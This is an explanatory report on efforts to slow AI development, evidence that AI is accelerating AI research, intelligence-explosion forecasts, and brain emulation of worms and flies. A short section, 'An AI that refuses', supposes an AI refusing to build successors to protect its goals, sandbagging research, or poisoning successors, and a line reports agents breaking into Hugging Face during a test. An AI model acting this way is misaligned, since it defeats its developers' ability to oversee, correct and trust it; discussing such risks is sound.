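Chalmers thought that if the process stopped, the most likely reason would be that someone chose to stop it. In 2026, some AI companies began to slow parts of their work. OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American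 AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run may have only a tiny effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can keep looking for improvements during the delay.

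Waiting before using each new model in the research would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead suggests that companies limit how much of their computing goes to making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking that they comply.

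| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| At most 15% of computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

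*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives similar estimates for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait delaying it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he dismisses the 14-day wait as slowing the car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

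Tadepalli's model is more encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent an explosion. At its central estimate, the returns to efficiency are so close to 1 that lowering them by about 6% would make progress fade. But regulators would have to know the actual returns, and the estimates are far too uncertain for that.

Companies find it hard to slow down alone because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but whatever its rivals do, it has a reason to race, either to overtake them or to avoid falling behind. Amodei gives a version of this reason when he calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown.

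An agreement would change the incentives only if each side could check that the others were keeping it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would require all the leading companies to take part, and credible proof that they had slowed down. Anthropic's own delay shows how hard such proof is to get. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the company had just finished one round of initial training and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway.

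A law could bind every company in a country at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover human-level AI, which is well short of what "superintelligence" usually means, and would stop the process before AI could take over the research, at least in the United States. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, adds that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, since developers elsewhere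 could otherwise continue.

A ban would also become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. At the efficiency growth that Tadepalli assumes, a given level of AI would need only about a hundredth as much computing power after five years, so a secret project could be much smaller. A ban that stopped most of the research would slow these improvements, but published methods would remain available. Governments could delay superintelligence for as long as they kept restraining its development, whereas the voluntary steps of 2026 delay it by weeks at most.

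### An AI that refuses

AI systems might also stop the process themselves. If an AI builds a more capable successor with different goals, the successor will use its greater abilities to pursue those goals instead of the AI's. People face the same problem when they build AI. Until the AI knows how to pass on its goals, it has a reason not to build a successor. Running faster or making more copies of itself might not carry this risk, so its refusal might not prevent a speed or collective superintelligence.

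As long as people control the training, one model's refusal to help build a successor would do little to slow the process. Its developers could retrain it or use another model, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Every system capable of the work would have to refuse. The reason for refusing would also disappear once an AI worked out how to make a successor share its goals, a research problem that more capable AI might be better at solving.

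An AI with goals of its own might pretend to cooperate rather than refuse openly. It could do the research badly, which would slow progress until someone noticed. Or it could do the research well but, as Chan and colleagues warn, "poison" the development of its successors so that they served its goals instead of the developers'.

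## How strong the feedback is inside AI companies

AI can speed up its own development long before it does all the research. If it helps a company's staff work faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed them up further. AI companies began to publish figures on this feedback in 2026, but most show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much faster AI improves as a result.

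### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality.

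Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would never have had anyone spend four years on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

A more informative measure is the share of research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic measured this share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If that 26% now took no time and AI did nothing else, the whole process would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if much of the 26% is optional work like the 800 fixes.

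OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full day to this count. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects a smaller increase in the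 overall pace of progress than in these figures.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI has improved most at research tasks with a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

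Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude Mythos Preview the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when they were wrong. The improvement since November 2025, when the best model scored 51% on the same test, is better evidence about Claude's judgement.

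In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

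Even if researchers really became four times as productive, progress would speed up less than fourfold, because they would still have to share the same computers. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain if the observed one was fourfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

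### Whether the models are improving faster

How fast the models improve reflects all of these effects, so it does not depend on what employees believe about their own productivity. In autumn 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

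The evidence METR could publish centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Scores analysed | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

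METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

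Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's conclusion went further than Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

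Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without AI systems helping with the research.

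A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. If AI doubled the pace once and later models added nothing more, progress would stay twice as fast. It would keep accelerating only if each further improvement in AI contributed enough to the research to raise the pace again.

### How much each improvement has to add

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback needs to be. They describe each step in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. They multiply these elasticities to get the strength of the loop. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability adds 3% to research effort, then a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1.5% to research effort. If either elasticity were close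 to zero, the loop would be weak even if the other were large.

The last step is from research effort back to efficiency, and the returns to research, r, measure its strength. If the product of all three numbers is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more computers.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability in ECI points, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if the switch made its research more than 15% more productive.

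The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point has raised productivity by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the average even lower.

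However, the average could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points made research only 1.3 times as productive, and the last six raised that to four times. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added nearly 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

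The threshold itself is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ so much. If research effort triples every year, the threshold varies as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 7% |

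All of these growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though some cover only the initial training of models and others cover the whole process. At the highest rate, the 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

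### Why another estimate finds a much larger gap

The technologist and author Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the intelligence explosion?*, an essay from September 2026, that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. The figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Different treatments of computing could explain much of the difference. The fourfold figure describes how much more the staff produce, but staff are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They also note that research as a whole gains less than the staff do, but their 9% does not adjust for this. If staff account for a third of research effort in the standard economic formula, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6,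 and the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger. If the true gain for staff was only twofold, it would have to be about 11 times stronger.

This adjustment alone reproduces Naam's range almost exactly, although Naam may have arrived at it differently. The adjustment is reasonable, and it makes the 9% look too high as an average. But METR later estimated that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly above the 1.6 in this calculation and already includes any delays caused by scarce computing. The gap is therefore probably closer to the bottom of Naam's range than to the top, unless METR's lower estimates are right.

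Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress could pass the threshold and then fade. For example, AI might improve only some of the algorithms used in training, and the rest would then slow progress, just as tasks that only people can do would. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up was on the kind of narrow, measurable problem where such a spurt is most likely.

The 15% threshold could instead be too high, because it leaves out the effect of revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to improve the next model. This loop is slower than the one through software, but it makes acceleration easier to sustain.

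Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the paper, they and their coauthors ask companies to publish their split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI, which would replace some of the guesses with measurements.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

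OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

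In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of what AI can do comes from this ability to predict text. He calls loss "log-perplexity". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

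Pretraining loss is now falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

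The figures might look like this if AI were already redesigning pretraining, but they would also look like this if OpenAI had fixed an old problem. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

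The published numbers fit this explanation well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, the total fall from 2022 to early 2026 would be only about 0.07. Most of the early fall therefore probably came with GPT-4, and hardly any progress followed for almost three years. The sevenfold figure exaggerates how unusual the recent surge is, because it compares the surge with a period when progress had mostly stalled.

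Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer. Loss measures only the prediction of the next piece of text, so it would miss that difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from their successes and failures. The article also adds Anthropic's own loss curve to OpenAI's.

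The fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall should slow once the company has used up the ideas and computing power it had saved. A steep fall that continued through 2027 would be much harder to explain unless AI was helping.

### Who expects an explosion, and when

Many of the people closest to AI research expect AI to take it over within a few years. Chan and colleagues project that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at its recent rate, AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They also think the gains from newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold for an explosion. The group includes Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Clark separately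 put the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in an "avalanche" as early as 2027.

The METR assessment moved some forecasts even earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's estimate extends a very steep curve from a short period in which AI may have taken over the easiest work first. But cautious forecasts have been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 15% to 30%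 in 2026.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, who doubted that a software explosion would go beyond one tenfold gain, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

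Mathematics is better evidence for the first of Patel's two predictions than for the second. In much of AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can quickly check whether an idea worked. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to such work than to cover everything, because skills with slow or unclear feedback may not improve as fast. In that case, AI could overtake the best AI researchers on Patel's schedule but take much longer to match the best experts in medicine or diplomacy.

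## How a brain could be copied, and what has been copied so far

A developer can train a better AI without knowing how any brain works, but to copy Ruth, the cello teacher, someone has to get the right information out of her brain and build a working model from it. Neuroscientists have practised these steps on small animals since the 1970s, and their results show which steps have become easier and which are still hard.

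### From a living brain to a running model

A brain works through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Most human neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. To emulate a brain, researchers need to know how its neurons connect and how each one responds to the signals it receives.

Researchers can measure neurons' responses only while the animal is alive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two main methods. Electrodes pick up single spikes, but from several thousand neurons at most. Researchers can also make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, and film the glow. This method reaches about a million neurons in a mouse, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, while some neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. Nobody has yet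 recorded over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart.

A map of the connections between a brain's neurons is called a connectome, and making one destroys the brain. Researchers treat the dead tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, so people have to proofread the result.

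An electron microscope shows where synapses are but reveals little about their chemistry, which affects how strongly each one acts. Most existing connectomes lack this chemical information. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, could supply some of it. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue enough for a light microscope to show single synapses and fluorescent labels on particular proteins.

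The next step is to turn the map into a program. A common model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, follows only its voltage, V:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input.

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, and τ determines how long that takes. Spikes from other neurons push the voltage up or down. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane.

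The model also needs a body and surroundings, because each movement an animal makes changes what it senses next. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human body would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several times as many. Simulating the brain itself would take vastly more. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a new emulation might have to learn to use its body, so Ruth's copy might need practice before it could play the cello.

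Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that someone could copy Ruth's brain without understanding how she thinks, given a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Someone who didn't know why a radio picks up music could still copy it part by part. But the copyist would have to know which features of each part matter.

### How much detail the model needs

The main unknown in brain emulation is how much detail a model can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels. The three coarsest treat groups of neurons or whole brain regions as single units, and the finest includes quantum effects. For the levels in between, they estimated what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time:

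| What the model tracks, in addition to the rows above | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4: connections and the firing of each neuron | 8 | 10¹⁸ |
| Level 5: voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10 | 10²² |
| Level 6: concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Level 7: concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
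| Level 8: the states of groups of proteins | 10⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Level 9: where those groups are within the cell | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Level 10: every single molecule | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴³ |

The figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for level 4 is probably ten times too low, since the roadmap's own assumptions (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. The website for the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also gives about 10¹⁹ operations a second for a human-scale model, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

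Simulating single molecules (level 10) takes about 10²⁵ times as much computing as simulating spiking neurons (level 4). In the roadmap's faster forecast, where computing becomes ten times cheaper roughly every 3.7 years, a million dollars would buy enough for level 4 in 2019, level 5 in 2033 and level 10 in 2111. In the slower forecast, the dates are 2042, 2068 and 2201. The 2019 date was too early. Researchers have tested a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 graphics processors, which cost far more than a million dollars, and it ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The connections between the processors limited its speed more than the processors themselves did.

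In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants hoped a coarser level would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, a participant, expected that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that a full emulation would probably need chemical detail as fine as level 6. Others thought capturing individual differences would take at least level 5. A model that behaves like a typical person might therefore need less detail than a model of Ruth.

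### Whether a model can ignore the levels below it

All of these models depend on what physicists call scale separation, meaning that the detail a model leaves out makes no important difference. An emulator lets a laptop run an old console's games by reproducing the console's logic, without simulating the electric currents in its chips. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain is more like the console. For example, a simple rule for how a synapse changes in strength might replace all the chemistry inside it.

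One objection to comparing a brain with a computer is that brains weren't designed. Engineers build computers in layers and make sure that small changes in voltage don't alter the result of a calculation. Evolution had no reason to keep a brain's chemistry separate from its signalling, and could use any effect that helped an animal survive.

Some experiments support the objection. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves mention one in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating one neuron at a time with light. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm makes more than 300, and some take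 effect within seconds.

These results are evidence against very simple models, but they don't show that a copy has to include every molecule. A model can represent a neuropeptide by its concentration, as level 6 does, just as an engineer can work with the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, even though no one designed gases in layers either. And since people think coherently despite the noise in their brains, the exact position of each molecule probably matters little. So the objection suggests that level 4 is too coarse, but it gives less reason to go all the way to level 10.

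Sandberg and Bostrom propose settling the question by experiment. Researchers would model the same small brain at several levels of detail and see how much they could remove before the model's behaviour changed. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, adds that such work could help philosophers, since emulation depends on philosophical assumptions about the mind. But the experiment needs at least one very detailed and accurate model to compare the others with, and no such model exists yet for any whole brain.

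### How much data a human brain contains

The connections in a human brain would take up little storage space. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and the strength of each is recorded in 4 bits, enough for 16 different values, the total is 50 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of hard drives. A usable map also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, which raises the total to about 500 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 8 petabytes is larger because they assumed ten times as many synapses and allowed 8 bytes for each.

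The images needed to find those synapses are enormous. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's outer layer, the images took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, images of a whole brain, which is 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, would take up 1.4 to 2.1 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). That is about 30 million times as much storage as the synapse strengths need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, with an image point every 10 nanometres, and about an exabyte (a thousandth of a zettabyte) for a mouse. Their website gives half as much for each, as would result from storing one byte per point instead of two.

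A laboratory would not have to keep all of this. Recent software can compress such images up to 128-fold, and the laboratory could delete the originals once software had traced a region. But deleting them would be risky until researchers know what a copy needs. If the shape of some structure inside the synapse turned out to matter, a file with only 4 bits per synapse would be useless.

### What a minimum standard requires

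Many published "brain simulations" use invented wiring or cover only a small part of the brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons (at least 90% in the survey and 95% on the website), follow an accurate connectome, and distinguish different types of cells. It must also treat each neuron as at least a single point that fires spikes, and run on the timescale of those spikes.

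A model could meet this standard and still be a bad copy, because faithfulness is judged separately, by how closely the model's predictions match the real animal. The standard also does not require the model to learn. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, sets a stricter standard in an introduction for general readers. There, a faithful emulation must also have connections that grow and disappear, several compartments in each neuron, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. He does not think any existing model is fully accurate biologically.

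### The worm that nobody has convincingly copied

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after spending 15 years tracing the neurons by hand with coloured pens. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sums up a common complaint from critics as "Still no convincing digital worm." These critics doubt that larger brains can be emulated if forty years have not been enough for 300 neurons.

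OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. In its original design, signals travelled from the neurons to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, they travel both ways. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. However, its developers checked the electrical behaviour of only five neurons against direct measurements. For the synapses, they searched for values that made the whole network's activity resemble recordings from living worms, and many different sets of values might do that.

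The worm's connectome contains much less information than its fame suggests. The original map combined tissue from five worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms. The connectome doesn't record the strength of each synapse, and no simulation includes the neuropeptides.

Recordings of living worms could fill in some of the missing values, but they are scarce. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Accuracy improved steadily with more data. Zanichelli and colleagues extended that trend to estimate that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

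The attempts to emulate the worm are strong evidence that a connectome alone is not enough to copy a brain. They are weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because researchers have never had the other data they need. The worm may also be unusually hard to copy, because few of its neurons seem to fire spikes and it relies heavily on chemical signals outside the synapses.

### What fruit fly models can predict

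A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in its case wiring alone has turned out to predict a good deal. After a consortium published a complete connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu turned it into one of the simplest models possible. All of the neurons follow the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with identical settings. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

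strength = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1),

where the sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second. The team inferred the signs from earlier predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron uses. Only W, a single number for the whole brain, had to be adjusted. The team chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

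The model then predicted which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which of them the fly needed for feeding or grooming. The team tested 164 predictions in real flies, for instance by switching neurons on or off, and 91% were correct. One correct prediction was that a group of taste neurons discourages feeding, which researchers had not known.

This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it concerns two circuits that researchers had already studied closely. The model has no hunger, hormones or memory, and its neurons stay silent unless stimulated. Success with flies may also be weak evidence that the method would work for people. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring is very similar from one fly to another and determines much of what the brain does, whereas learning plays a larger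 part in the mammalian cortex. Ruth's knowledge of the cello came from forty years of practice, so a model of a typical brain would not include it.

A second team modelled part of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons. The team took the wiring from a connectome and set the unknown values by training the model to detect movement in film clips. The model's neurons then behaved much like those in living flies, although the team had not trained the model on recordings of neural activity. The model worked much less well when the team gave it incorrect wiring or the wrong signs for connections (excitatory or inhibitory), which suggests that the connectome was important. Jakob Macke, who worked on the model, said in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that he hopes such models will become accurate enough to help plan experiments rather than explain them afterwards.

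### Giving the fly a body

In 2026, several teams connected fly brains to virtual bodies. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the whole connectome to control a simulated fly. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows the virtual fly following a taste towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating.

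Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest than the announcement. The company combined Shiu's model with the vision model and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain and commands back to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Eon uses a handful of them to control direction and speed, while separate software, which Eon trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The signals from the eyes are "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly influence what the fly does.

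Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is faithful. Within two weeks of Eon's announcement, another team controlled a virtual fly's body with a neural network based on a worm's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, the trained software must be able to produce much of the behaviour whatever brain it is attached to.

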